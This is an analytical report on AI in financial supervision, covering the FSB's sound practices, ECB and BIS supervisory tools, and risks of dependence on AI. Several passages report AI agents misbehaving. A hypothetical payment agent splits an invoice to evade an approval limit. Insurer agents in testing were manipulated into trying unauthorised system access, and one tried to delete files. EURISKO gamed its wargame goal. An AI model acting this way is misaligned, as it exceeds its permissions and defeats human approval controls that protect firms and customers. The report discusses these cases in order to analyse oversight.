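The FSB has tried to supply some of the detail missing from general rules. In November 2024 it judged that existing frameworks dealt with many of the weaknesses AI might create, but that they might need more work. It published draft advice for financial firms on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final text on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the practices in the final version. The first four concern the whole organisation, and the other eight cover particular AI systems from inception to retirement.

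| Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Keep AI in line with its strategy and the risks it is willing to take |
| 2. Governance and accountability | Make clear who is responsible for what |
| 3. AI risk management | Record its uses of AI and include them in its existing risk controls |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update skills and controls as the technology changes |
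| 5. Risk assessment | Assess each use's importance and risks before launch and afterwards |
| 6. Technology selection | Choose a kind of AI that suits the job |
| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Favour models it can explain where appropriate, and add controls where it can't |
| 9. Performance management | Test systems regularly and monitor them in use |
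| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy |
| 11. Cyber and IT security | Prepare for threats specific to AI |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage its dependence on AI suppliers and plan for disruption |

Most of this would be sensible advice about any complicated software, but the parts about AI agents are more specific. In the June draft, the FSB suggested that firms give each agent its own identifier, restrict its direct access to payment systems, keep a trail of its transactions and require human approval for payments above a certain value. The FSB went further in the final text, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and it calls more intensive oversight critical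 in higher-risk uses.

For example, a firm might let an AI agent pay known suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. The agent would need a person's approval to pay a larger sum, send money to a new bank account or spend more than £20,000 in a day. This lets staff focus on the payments most likely to cause trouble, but it helps only if they check each payment properly before approving it.

The FSB also dropped its draft suggestion that firms with many agents adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

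That seems right. Some controls on staff work whatever a person's motives, and a firm can apply them to software too. A clerk without the payroll password can't alter the payroll, and neither can an agent without it. Other controls depend on the clerk wanting to keep her job and knowing, without a written rule, what her manager would object to. A firm that relied on those for its agents would have less protection than it thought. In one case from the final report, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no authority to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

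The FSB's withdrawal of the phrase "synthetic employees" after about four months also supports the argument that detailed AI rules age quickly. Because the phrase was only in draft advice, the FSB could delete it without asking any parliament to change a law.

The final practices are advice too. Firms can tailor them to their size and risks, and the FSB says they aren't binding international standards. The Global Financial Markets Association, a lobby group for large financial firms, commented on the draft in a letter of 21 July that welcomed the consultation and thanked the FSB for its leadership (GFMA, 2026).

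Supervisors may still ask a bank why it departs from voluntary advice. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects such questions and suggests that readers compare their own controls with the FSB's list. But another law firm, Orrick (2026), notes that the FSB didn't design the June draft to deal with the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although the FSB thought some of the practices would help.

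### Whether liability deters what nobody foresaw

Accountability is hardest to rely on when an AI agent does something no manager expected. Suppose a bank's agent pays invoices and must get approval for any payment above £10,000. Staff tell it to clear a backlog by Friday. It splits a £60,000 invoice into seven smaller payments, none of which needs approval, and the invoice turns out to be fraudulent.

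The bank loses the money even if all its managers behaved sensibly, so it has a reason to use fewer agents or give them less to spend, even when it can't predict how they will cause harm. But the regulator can penalise a manager only if she failed to take reasonable steps. If nobody in her job could have expected the agent to cause this kind of harm, she can't be penalised for it, so the threat of a fine can't have made her more careful.

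Whether the manager took reasonable steps depends largely on how specifically she had to foresee the problem. She probably couldn't have predicted the seven payments, but she could have predicted that an agent under pressure to finish a job might find a way round a limit. Since October 2026 the FSB has also warned firms in writing about agents that misread their goals. If that general foresight is enough, reasonable steps would include a cap on the agent's total daily payments, tests in which colleagues try to make it misbehave, and a way to halt it. The FSB's advice is voluntary, but it may still have some legal effect, because a manager who ignored it would find it harder to argue that she had acted reasonably.

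The Senior Managers Regime also partly addresses Danielsson and Uthemann's worry that nobody will be able to tell who was responsible after an AI failure. The manager's written statement establishes much of that responsibility in advance, so a regulator can identify whose conduct to examine without first working out which part of the software went wrong. The regulator still needs records of what the manager did and failed to do. In its draft, the FSB suggests that firms log the tools an agent uses and the main steps it takes, which would provide some of those records.

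Even so, a penalty comes after the harm. In its draft, the FSB acknowledges that once a firm uses many agents, people can't realistically monitor their decisions in real time, and that some of the agents' actions may be impossible to reverse. It also says that firms and individuals remain accountable when machines do most of the monitoring. These positions are compatible, but effective oversight also requires someone who understands the system and someone with the power to stop it. A fine provides neither, though the threat of one gives firms a reason to arrange both beforehand.

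That reason gets weaker when the possible damage exceeds what the firm could pay. If a bank has £2 billion of capital and its AI could do £5 billion of damage to other people, the shareholders can lose at most £2 billion, so they have too little reason to spend money preventing the other £3 billion of losses. This problem existed long before banks used AI, and it is one reason regulators set capital requirements and don't rely on penalties alone.

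Liability is least effective against harm that many firms cause together, such as the crash that follows when fifty funds sell the same bond at once. This could happen even if every fund's managers had followed the rules and taken every reasonable precaution, including testing their AI agent carefully. A defender of the existing rules could reply that macroprudential powers exist for this case and can be used whatever the technology. But authorities would still need to know that the funds were likely to sell together. To discover that forty of the fifty use the same AI supplier, for example, an authority would have to ask all of them, because each manager can report only her own fund's supplier.

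## The view that AI strengthens supervision while people decide

Supervisors already receive more loan files, board minutes, capital plans and complaints than they can read, and asking funds who supplies their AI would add to the reading. Many central banks think AI should do much of this reading while people keep making the decisions. Staff at the World Bank and at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own jointly, have made a similar case. This proposal is more modest than Danielsson and Uthemann's because it needs no permanent link to banks' own AI and gives the software no power to act.

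### The argument from scarce staff

*AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), starts from a shortage of supervisory staff. Even rich countries can't examine every risky activity at a bank, so they concentrate staff on the most dangerous ones. Authorities often lack the staff even for those, and most can't easily hire more. But they can get more from their current supervisors, who spend much of their time collecting data, cross-checking it and asking banks for what is missing.

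Suppose a supervisor spends three days a week assembling information and two days questioning it. If AI halves the time she spends assembling it, she has three and a half days for questioning, 75% more than before. This assumes her authority doesn't use the time saved to assign her more banks.

The World Bank paper expects people to remain the decision-makers on all critical matters, even in the long term. It also expects AI to run some supervisory processes from end to end where they need no professional judgement, so a good deal depends on who decides which processes those are. (The World Bank used generative AI to draft some sections of the paper and says that it reviewed them for accuracy.)

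In his speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Machado (2025), a member of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), puts less weight on saving time than on improving quality. He thinks quality is the main gain because AI lets a supervisor draw on far more sources before reaching a conclusion. AI may also make supervision more consistent, since two teams that put the same question to the same data are more likely to get the same answer. But he says financial stability has no well-defined target for a machine to optimise, so he wants human judgement to be central to any output that materially affects a bank.

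Authorities in poorer countries take a similar view. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision*, another World Bank report (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), concludes that supervisors should keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their reasons. The second condition is harder to meet, because a supervisor can sign a letter to a bank without understanding the problem, but one who can explain the letter without quoting the software has probably understood it.

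### Two tools at the European Central Bank

The ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks together with national authorities, so its staff deal with documents in many languages. Its tool Athena takes in news articles, bank documents and earlier supervisory assessments, and lets users search, extract and compare them in one place. According to Central Banking's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the ECB built it for more than 1,000 supervisors and over 5 million documents. Athena can also translate loan files from the local language into English for inspectors, summarise key points and show its sources.

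For example, an inspector might want to know which banks have put off revaluing the office buildings they lend against. Athena finds relevant passages in the files of eleven banks. The inspector opens all eleven, discards three that are about something else, and writes to the other eight banks. These checks would not reveal any relevant passages that Athena missed.

Without Athena, the inspector would probably ask each bank's supervisory team, have some files translated and wait a few weeks. She could still do her job, though she might ask fewer questions that cover many banks at once.

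Another ECB tool, Heimdall, helps with "fit and proper" assessments, which decide whether someone is suitable to help run a bank. The bank fills in a questionnaire about the candidate. Heimdall reads it, translates it where necessary and highlights passages for a supervisor, who decides whether to ask more questions, approve the candidate or object. Machado stresses that "Heimdall does not decide". The ECB has used the tool since June 2022. Without it, staff would have to read and translate the questionnaires themselves, as they did before, and candidates would wait longer, but banks would keep operating.

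### Comparing a bond with the rules

Neither of those descriptions gives much detail on how the AI reaches its results. *Supervisory screening with large language models*, a BIS bulletin by Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), describes an experimental tool more fully. The tool checks the terms of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital because investors can lose their money, or receive shares instead, if the bank gets into serious trouble. The capital rules specify when this must happen, but an extra condition in the prospectus, which sets out what investors agreed to, could stop the bond from absorbing losses when the bank needs it to.

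The researchers give the rules and a prospectus to GPT-5.5 Pro, a large language model from OpenAI. The model pairs clauses that deal with the same requirement, quotes both, and flags where the prospectus narrows, extends, omits, obscures or contradicts the rule. Because the model's answers can vary between runs, the researchers repeat the comparison for a total of five runs and rank the flags by how often they recur.

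The model produced 576 flags for ten of Europe's largest banks. Merging duplicates left 193 distinct differences, of which 45 appeared in all five runs and another 34 in four. Those 79 make up the list for supervisors and lawyers, who decide whether each difference is allowed and whether it matters. An authority that caught a serious difference before the bank issued the bond could ask it to change the wording.

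Ranking flags by how often they recur is a sensible way to filter out random errors, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The model could misread a clause the same way five times. It could also spot a serious problem in only one run, and that flag would be among the 56 that appeared once. Withdrawing the tool would disrupt nothing now because it is still a research procedure. An authority that adopted it could go back to reading prospectuses in full if it still had lawyers who knew how.

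### Sorting complaints

Consumer complaints can show a supervisor that a bank is mistreating its customers, but many arrive as scans or handwritten letters. Wellington and Resch, in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, describe a prototype that Abhi, a Pakistani company, built for an unnamed central bank in the Middle East. The prototype extracts the text of a complaint in Arabic or English, identifies the main themes, and produces a structured record and a short summary in both languages. Supervisors could then see, for example, that complaints about one bank's card fees had tripled in a month, and question the bank.

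The central bank was still considering whether to put the system into operation. If it did and later had to withdraw the system, it could probably manage without it. Central banks typically receive thousands of complaints a year. At ten minutes each, sorting 6,000 complaints by hand would take 1,000 hours, which is less than one full-time job.

The central bank is also exploring a version that would link each complaint to a predefined response, taking account of the complaint's urgency and regulatory importance. This could weaken human review more than summaries do, because staff may have no reason to read a complaint that the system has rated as trivial, whereas a clerk who disagrees with a summary can still read the letter.

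### How many authorities use AI

The trade publication Central Banking surveys supervisors every year. Its *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* puts the share of institutions using AI at 24.2% in 2025 and about three quarters in 2026. The 2025 survey had 33 respondents, according to *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, so eight used AI. In 2026, nine of the 35 respondents said they used none, which leaves 26 that did. The same institutions may not have answered both times, and, as in the British survey of firms, AI users may have been more likely to reply.

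Much of this use is fairly light. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* lists summarising and preparing documents as the most common uses, while 16 institutions (45.7% of respondents) used AI to analyse data. The ECB and an authority where a few people summarise reports with a chatbot would both count as users.

Fernández, Charnay and colleagues give a much less impressive picture in an analysis published by the rating company S&P Global. They draw on a 2025 survey in which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions surveyed 148 supervisors about how far authorities had got with generative AI. The last column assumes that all 148 answered the question.

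| Stage reached with generative AI | Share of authorities | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet applicable to their work | 36% | 53 |
| Initial exploration | 30% | 44 |
| Pilot programmes | 16% | 24 |
| Limited deployment | 16% | 24 |
| Sustained deployment with continuous improvement | 2% | 3 |

The two surveys can both be right, since one counted any use of AI and the other found that only 2% of authorities had generative AI in sustained use. Fernández and colleagues contrast that 2% with the 30% of financial institutions that claimed to have fully deployed generative AI. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out authorities with limited deployment. If partial use counts on both sides, the figures are 18% of authorities and 73% of firms, so firms lead by about four to one instead of fifteen to one.

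The gap in AI use between authorities in rich and poor countries is less clear. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, by CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people, says in its summary that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use AI-powered suptech, compared with 53% in emerging and developing ones. But its main text gives the same percentages for all suptech, including tools without AI. The main text is probably right, because it also says that only 30% of 120 authorities in emerging and developing economies were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, up from 17% in 2024, which would be hard to reconcile with 53% using AI.

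Boeddu and colleagues surveyed 27 authorities in these countries, 17 of them in Africa. Many used ordinary chatbots to draft and summarise documents, but none of the African authorities used AI for core work such as inspections or spotting unusual data. One authority outside Africa had a tool that checks a bank's loans for expected losses the bank hasn't properly recognised. The report describes plans for many more such tools within a year, but the sample is small.

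### Claimed and measured benefits

Authorities report that AI saves them a lot of time on some tasks. CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, worked with the University of Trento on a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. Fernández and colleagues report that the tool cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. They also interviewed an unnamed central bank whose AI agent helps analyse risks at the firms it supervises. The agent cut a review from a week to less than a day and could find problems that manual checks might miss.

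These claims may well be true, but neither comes with an error rate, and it isn't clear whether the shorter times include human checking. If a CONSOB analyst needed an hour to verify the tool's findings, the total would be 70 minutes, and the saving would still be about 70%, rather than 96%.

The broader survey evidence has a similar weakness. CGAP reports that 71% of authorities surveyed in emerging and developing economies said suptech had streamlined their work, 64% that it had improved their data, and 62% that it had helped them detect or reduce risks. These figures again cover suptech in general, and the respondents were rating tools that their own institutions had chosen. Machado gives no figures for the improvement in quality that he considers AI's main benefit. In *Making Suptech Work*, Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues use survey data from 112 authorities to study what leads an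 authority from a first trial to full deployment, not whether supervision improves afterwards.

The BIS bulletin has better evidence, because the researchers tested their tool on two bond disputes whose history they knew. In March 2023 the Swiss regulator wrote off about 16.5 billion francs of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds after the bank received emergency public loans. Swiss rules required such bonds to allow a write-off before public support arrived. The prospectus added a condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy or be about to improve it, and bondholders are still fighting in court over whether the loans met this condition. The model flagged the added condition in all five runs.

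The other case involved the Indian lender Yes Bank, whose 2013 bond required shareholders to bear losses before bondholders did. The rules later dropped that requirement, and the bank's 2016 and 2017 bonds followed the new rules. When the authorities rescued Yes Bank in 2020, holders of the newer bonds lost everything, while the 2013 bond survived. In all five runs, the model flagged the 2013 bond's wording as contradicting the 2020 rules, and it didn't raise the same flag for the 2016 and 2017 bonds.

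GPT-5.5 Pro could have read about both disputes during training, so the researchers removed names, dates and other identifying details. When they also rewrote the clauses so that the prospectus and the rule agreed, the model no longer reported its original findings. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the text it was given. But both cases were chosen because they contained an important difference, so two successes can't show how often the model would miss one. The researchers say authorities would need to test the tool on documents that experts had assessed independently, to learn how many of its flags matter and how many serious differences it misses.

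An ECB working paper tested whether AI could warn of a crisis. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes the paper's indicator, SPOT, which uses language models to read financial news from 2005 to 2026. For each article, the models estimate how likely a harmful event is, how bad it would be, when it would strike and where it would come from. The combined score rose before the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also improved estimates of how badly the economy might do in a bad year, especially when used with measures of existing weaknesses in the financial system.

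The improved forecasts are a measured benefit, but the record on crises deserves more caution, partly because there are only a few crises to test against. A recently trained language model's training data also covers what happened next, so the model may rate a 2007 article about American mortgages as more alarming than a careful reader would have at the time. The BIS researchers could guard against this by hiding names and rewriting clauses, but that is much harder with twenty years of news. A convincing test would have to use events that happen after the model's training ends.

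None of these studies compares examiners who use AI with similar examiners who don't. The evidence supports the claim that AI can find relevant passages in long documents, and makes it plausible that this saves time. No one yet knows whether supervisors who use AI catch more failing banks.

### What would happen without the tools

None of the tools described here appears essential yet. Athena comes closest because of its scale. If 1,000 supervisors split 5 million documents, each would have 5,000 to read. At 20 minutes a document, that would take almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of work. But nobody read all of them before Athena existed. Without it, supervisors would go back to reading a selection, and the quality of supervision would depend more on how well they chose.

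The number of users is also a poor guide to dependence. PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors* quotes Elizabeth McCaul, then on the ECB's Supervisory Board, who counted 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users. But undated ECB slides describe a campaign of roadshows, training and "ambassadors" to get supervisors to use the tools they already had. The need for a campaign suggests that supervisors could still work without those tools.

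Decisions about data could change this. Dohotaru and colleagues want authorities to collect raw data, sometimes down to individual transactions, instead of the summary tables banks now fill in. A supervisor can read 30 pages of tables, but not 40 million payments. If the authority stops collecting the tables, it can't easily return to the old method when its AI fails. Ordinary statistical software could do part of the AI's job, but only if someone at the authority maintained it.

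Staffing could have the same effect. If an authority uses the time AI saves to give each supervisor twice as many banks, it will find it hard to stop using AI. The FCA's planned agent for about 9,000 small firms might become essential if the FCA never hires the people who could supervise those firms without it.

### Decisions that start from a summary

AI can influence a decision long before an authority depends on it. Suppose a supervisor uses an AI summary of a 200-page loan file. According to the summary, the borrower missed two payments but has since caught up. She checks the linked sources, confirms both claims, decides that the loan is sound enough and closes the file. But the summary left out an auditor's doubt, on page 140, about whether the borrower's main customer exists. The supervisor made the decision, but the AI had selected the facts she considered. Links to sources are a good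 way to catch invented facts, but they offer little protection against omissions like this one.

Defenders of the approach could correctly point out that senior officials have always relied on summaries, usually written by junior staff who also leave things out, and that a tired junior may omit more than a good model does. But different people tend to miss different things, while a single model may make the same omission in every file at every bank. Relying on the model could therefore leave an authority with a larger gap in what it knows, even if the model makes fewer errors than the average junior.

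Comparisons can also influence supervisors' decisions. iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek news report from September, says that the ECB's supervisory arm is turning to AI to compare its findings and measures across the whole system. If six of eight banks with a similar weakness received only a warning letter, a supervisor who had planned something tougher may well send a letter too. This consistency is usually welcome, because banks with the same problem should get the same treatment. But if the first six letters were too lenient, supervisors who follow the comparison will repeat the mistake.

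Banks may also use AI to write what they send to supervisors. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (November 2026) reports that 85% of the banks it supervises use generative AI. The ECB asked all of them to submit plans by the end of October for managing the risks of the most advanced AI models, and it is now assessing the replies. Some banks probably used AI to draft their plans. If supervisors then relied on AI to summarise them, a bank could seem well prepared mainly because its software writes good plans.

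Machado calls this "AI talking to AI" and warns that it could hide the underlying risks. He recommends sampling raw data, comparing banks' accounts with independent indicators and questioning anything that looks too neat. To test a bank's plan for cyber defences, a supervisor might pick ten of the bank's servers and check whether they have the security updates the plan describes. This would be much better evidence than a summary of the plan, but it would also use up some of the time the AI had saved.

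## The view that some decisions should not depend on AI

Supervisors may sign every letter to a bank and still be unable to write one without AI. Some economists and AI researchers therefore conclude that authorities should settle early which decisions must never depend on AI, because a limit is much harder to introduce once people have organised their work around a system.

Much of the material for this view comes from the economists Danielsson and Uthemann, even though they want authorities to run AI of their own. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) sets out their six criteria for judging whether AI suits a task, and by those criteria AI is very poorly suited to a financial crisis. They don't propose a ban, because they doubt that one would last.

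### Six criteria

The paper rates a range of tasks that authorities perform. Routine fraud checks and a global systemic crisis are at opposite ends.

| Criterion | What it asks | Routine fraud checks | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Is there enough relevant data to learn from? | Ample | Very rare or not available |
| Mutability of rules | Do authorities change the rules in response to events? | Very low | Full |
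| Objectives | Can anyone state clearly what the AI should achieve? | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority | Can one official decide, or does it take a committee or several bodies? | Single | Multiple and international |
| Responsibility | Is it clear which people answer for any damage? | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences | How bad can a mistake be? | Small | Very severe |

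A system that looks for stolen cards can learn from many past frauds. If it blocks an honest payment, the customer soon complains and can have the payment released by phone. The law on using other people's cards does not change from week to week. The aim is easy to state, one employee could make the decision alone, and the bank is responsible for it.

Suppose several international banks are failing over a weekend. Few past cases resemble this one, and the government may change the law overnight, as Switzerland did when Credit Suisse collapsed. Ministers want to protect depositors, spend little public money and avoid rewarding the bankers, but they can't fully do all three. Authorities in several countries have to agree. Inquiries into who was to blame may last for years, and the cost can reach several trillion dollars.

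The criteria have no weights and no cut-off, so they are less help with tasks that fall between the extremes. For the failure of a small bank, the paper rates the data as limited, the rules as partly changeable, the objectives as clear and the consequences as moderate. Those ratings don't settle whether an AI should choose the bank's buyer.

The criteria also measure whether AI suits a task, not whether an authority or a bank can safely depend on it. A fault in a fraud check matters little if it affects one payment, but a lot if it blocks two million cards on the same morning. A task can therefore suit AI and still need a backup.

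### Why crises suit AI badly

A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, according to the database Danielsson and Uthemann use. AI therefore has few crises to learn from, and false alarms become a serious problem. Suppose an AI monitor checks for trouble every week and raises a false alarm in only 1% of quiet weeks. Over 43 years, it would produce about 22 false alarms for each crisis year. If it covered 50 separate weaknesses with the same error rate, it would produce about 1,100, and staff would probably stop reading them long before a real crisis.

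Crises share some causes: firms borrow too much, everyone wants cash at the same time, and nobody knows which other firms are in trouble. But these causes are too general for an AI to work out which of a million figures to examine. Before 2008, the figures that mattered were those on American subprime mortgages inside complicated securities, and authorities worked that out only afterwards. Authorities also usually try to prevent crises they see coming, so the ones that happen tend to be those nobody expected.

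People also change their behaviour when authorities change theirs. If a central bank rescues one kind of fund, investors may put more money into those funds because they expect another rescue, and data from before the rescue becomes a poor guide to what investors will do. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could learn many of these reactions from past policy changes, but it couldn't learn the reaction to a policy that nobody has tried. Some of the best crisis policies were new at the time. One of their examples is Sweden's 1992 scheme for separating failing banks' bad assets from their good ones.

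### What later progress has changed

Part of this argument is out of date. The paper described the AI of its day as matching patterns without understanding them as people do, and said that putting policy decisions in context would take a future kind of AI. It also assumed that an AI's skill at a task depends mainly on data about that task.

Large language models have weakened that last assumption in particular. Disputes over bonds like those of Credit Suisse and Yes Bank are rare, yet GPT-5.5 Pro found the important clauses by comparing the prospectuses with the rules. A model might also use bank law, company accounts and histories of earlier crises to suggest a sensible response to a new one. The shortage of crisis data is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2023.

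The shortage still makes it hard to tell whether a model is any good. A bank can test its fraud system against thousands of known frauds, but an authority might wait decades to find out whether a model that did well on easier work can also be trusted in a crisis.

It also remains hard to tell an AI what to aim for. Danielsson and Uthemann describe EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that won naval wargames by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. When they asked ChatGPT whether admirals may do this, it gave a sensible answer, though its training data probably included accounts of EURISKO. Current models seem to have much of this common sense, but the FSB's October warning about agents suggests that the problem persists.

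More capable AI wouldn't prevent panics either. Suppose two banks hold the same bond. Each does best to keep it as long as the other does, but if one is going to sell, the other wants to sell first. Two perfectly rational systems could both sell because each predicts that the other will. Danielsson and Uthemann later built a formal model in which crises are faster and more severe when AI systems use the same data, act quickly and react to each other in this way.

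Political legitimacy doesn't depend on ability. Suppose a failing bank has £20 billion of deposits above the insured limit, and the government can either use public money to protect these deposits or let the depositors lose some of their money. Even if an AI predicted the results of both choices exactly, taxpayers and depositors would disagree about who should pay. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that only political leaders have the legitimacy to decide this, especially if it means changing or bypassing the law. Central bankers aren't elected, but they act within a mandate from parliament, which can summon them to explain their decisions.

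### Dependence by stealth

An authority could accept all of this, declare that its AI only gives advice, and become dependent on it anyway. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that to happen because AI is cheap and often better than people at routine work. People who trust it with simple tasks then come to trust it with harder ones, as happens in banks. In a VoxEU column, Danielsson and Uthemann predict that AI use will probably grow "by stealth" even at authorities that prefer to be prudent.

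A central bank could come to depend on AI without anyone there deciding that it should. Suppose an AI system estimates every morning how much cash banks will need. Its estimates are more accurate than the staff's, so after a year nobody redoes them by hand. In the third year, the system also starts to recommend how much to lend. By the fifth year, four of the analysts who used to do this work have left, and the central bank hasn't replaced them.

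Then, one Sunday night, the system recommends lending £30 billion before markets open and predicts that three banks will otherwise fail. The governor can refuse, but unless she is willing to risk the three failures, she needs another plan by morning, and the people who could have written one have left. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that in a case like this the AI has in effect become the decision-maker. They add that it may present one sensible option and one disastrous one, as human advisers sometimes do when they want a particular answer.

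A governor with several human advisers can have them challenge each other and ask the one who disagrees to explain why. She loses most of this ability if they have all consulted the same AI system, or if the system is her only adviser.

The two economists expect that by the end of this process it may be impossible to turn the AI off because it performs vital functions, whereas today an exchange can halt trading in a sudden crash. They write that AI in a sense "optimises to become irreplaceable", but their argument holds even if the AI has no aims. The AI would become irreplaceable if the central bank left the four posts unfilled and kept no other way to do the work.

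There is still little evidence of dependence by stealth. The casual use of chatbots at authorities in poorer countries fits the first step of that process, but the ECB's campaign to get supervisors to use its tools doesn't. Whether such dependence develops also rests largely on how readily people accept a machine's advice, which researchers have studied in experiments.

### Institutions that need fewer people

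*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from single institutions to whole economies and states. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they can't function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials willing to carry out orders. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. If AI did most of that work, companies and states would have less reason to care what people want, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper's partial precedent is the "rentier state", which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to its citizens because it needs less of their tax.

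Competition drives the process, as it does in Danielsson's account of banks. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. A graduate who thinks software will soon read all the loan files has little reason to spend five years learning to read them. If enough graduates think so, the authority will have to use the software because it can't find anyone who can do the work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make decisions but ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. Financial oversight has a similar problem. An authority with hundreds of inspectors depends on their cooperation, and inspectors who think it is going easy on a well-connected bank can object, resign or talk to a member of parliament. If the authority replaced most of its inspectors with AI, this check would become much weaker without any change in the law.

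The paper describes a mechanism but does not measure it. It also argues that the mechanism could lead to human extinction, a far more speculative claim than financial authorities need to accept to worry about their inspectors. Its more immediately useful suggestion is to track the change, for instance by measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. The 2026 British survey asked how much autonomy firms allow their agents, but not how much money those agents spend unsupervised.

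### Many firms, one model

A bank that keeps its own staff and a tested backup might still contribute to a different kind of dependence. Gensler (2023), then chair of America's Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* that firms may behave like a herd if they get the same signal from a shared base model or data supplier.

Suppose each of 100 funds has a 1% chance this year of a serious error in its AI model. If the funds use unrelated models, about one will make such an error, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If they all use the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make the error together. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, so a supervisor who looked at the funds one at a time would see no difference. Adding another 100 funds that used the same model wouldn't make a shared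 error less likely.

Gensler expected that regulators would need to update their guidance on model risk but that this wouldn't be enough, because the guidance mainly deals with risks inside each firm.

Two Federal Reserve economists have since worked out the argument mathematically. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives only their own views, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show that when agents share a model, the risk of the whole group can't fall below a certain level, however many agents there are. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this minimum risk and that authorities must limit dependence on any single foundation model beforehand.

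Their result about monitoring depends partly on how they model a single agent. They assume that review can't intercept an irreversible action, so only prevention works. A completed payment to a thief often fits this assumption, but a loan approval doesn't if the bank waits a day before paying out the money. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and the economists say that fitting the model to real data is still an open problem.

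Experiments with AI traders have had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, a 2025 study of simulated markets, language models mostly traded near an asset's true value and produced weaker bubbles than people usually do. But their final results were more alike than people's, which suggests less variety in strategy. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents did disagree with each other, and traded more when they disagreed more, but that they acted on their expectations more directly than people do. Weaker bubbles would be welcome, but there is a risk that the traders' shared expectation is wrong, and experiments using an asset with a known value are a poor test of what would happen then.

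Using different suppliers might not be enough to prevent herding. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that AI is good at finding the best way to measure a risk and then the best way to manage it. Firms that all find the best method will tend to buy and sell together.

### The case against limits

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. VoxEU's *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* warns that authorities that can't keep pace will supervise ineffectively and face a higher risk of crisis. The FSB wrote in its June consultation that responsible adoption of AI reduces risks to financial stability, which implies that a firm can be too cautious. Its practices still allow for caution. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the first four should inform whether a firm adopts an AI technology at all.

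Human crisis managers fail too. In 2008 no authority had an overview of the market for structured credit. Danielsson and Uthemann admit that people struggle with crises for many of the same reasons AI does, and that people could benefit most from AI's help in crises. So a model's weakness in a crisis isn't by itself a reason to prefer people. Danielsson and Uthemann think people have an advantage when they decide together, because ministers, central bankers, judges and bankers bring different training and interests, and in an emergency they share information they had kept to themselves. Even so, members of a committee can persuade one another to make a bad decision.

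The most practical objection is that firms would evade limits on the use of AI. Danielsson says in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that competition between banks leaves authorities unable to slow the move to autonomous AI. If a rule required a bank's treasurer to make the final decision, she could sign whatever the system proposed, and a supervisor would struggle to prove that she hadn't thought about it. Kulveit and colleagues favour mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they concede that the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and that countries that impose one may lose ground to countries that don't. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

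These objections are much stronger against a limit on banks than against one on authorities, because a central bank doesn't lose customers to competitors that decide faster. Danielsson observes, as a criticism, that supervisors feel little pressure to adopt AI. This suggests that they could keep to a limit if they chose one.

### What a workable limit would look like

A rule that people must be able to reach certain decisions by the deadline without AI would be better than banning AI from crisis work or allowing it only to advise. A ban would lose useful help, and an advice-only rule would have allowed everything that happened at the imaginary central bank. A short list of these decisions could include whether to lend to a failing bank, whether to close it, whether to suspend a market, and who bears the losses. AI could still gather the facts, run scenarios and look for faults in the staff's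 plans.

For those decisions, staff could write down at least two options before they open the AI's recommendation. The governor would then have had a real choice on Sunday night, even if the other plan was perhaps worse. The authority could rehearse them once or twice a year with the system switched off and publish whether it met the deadline.

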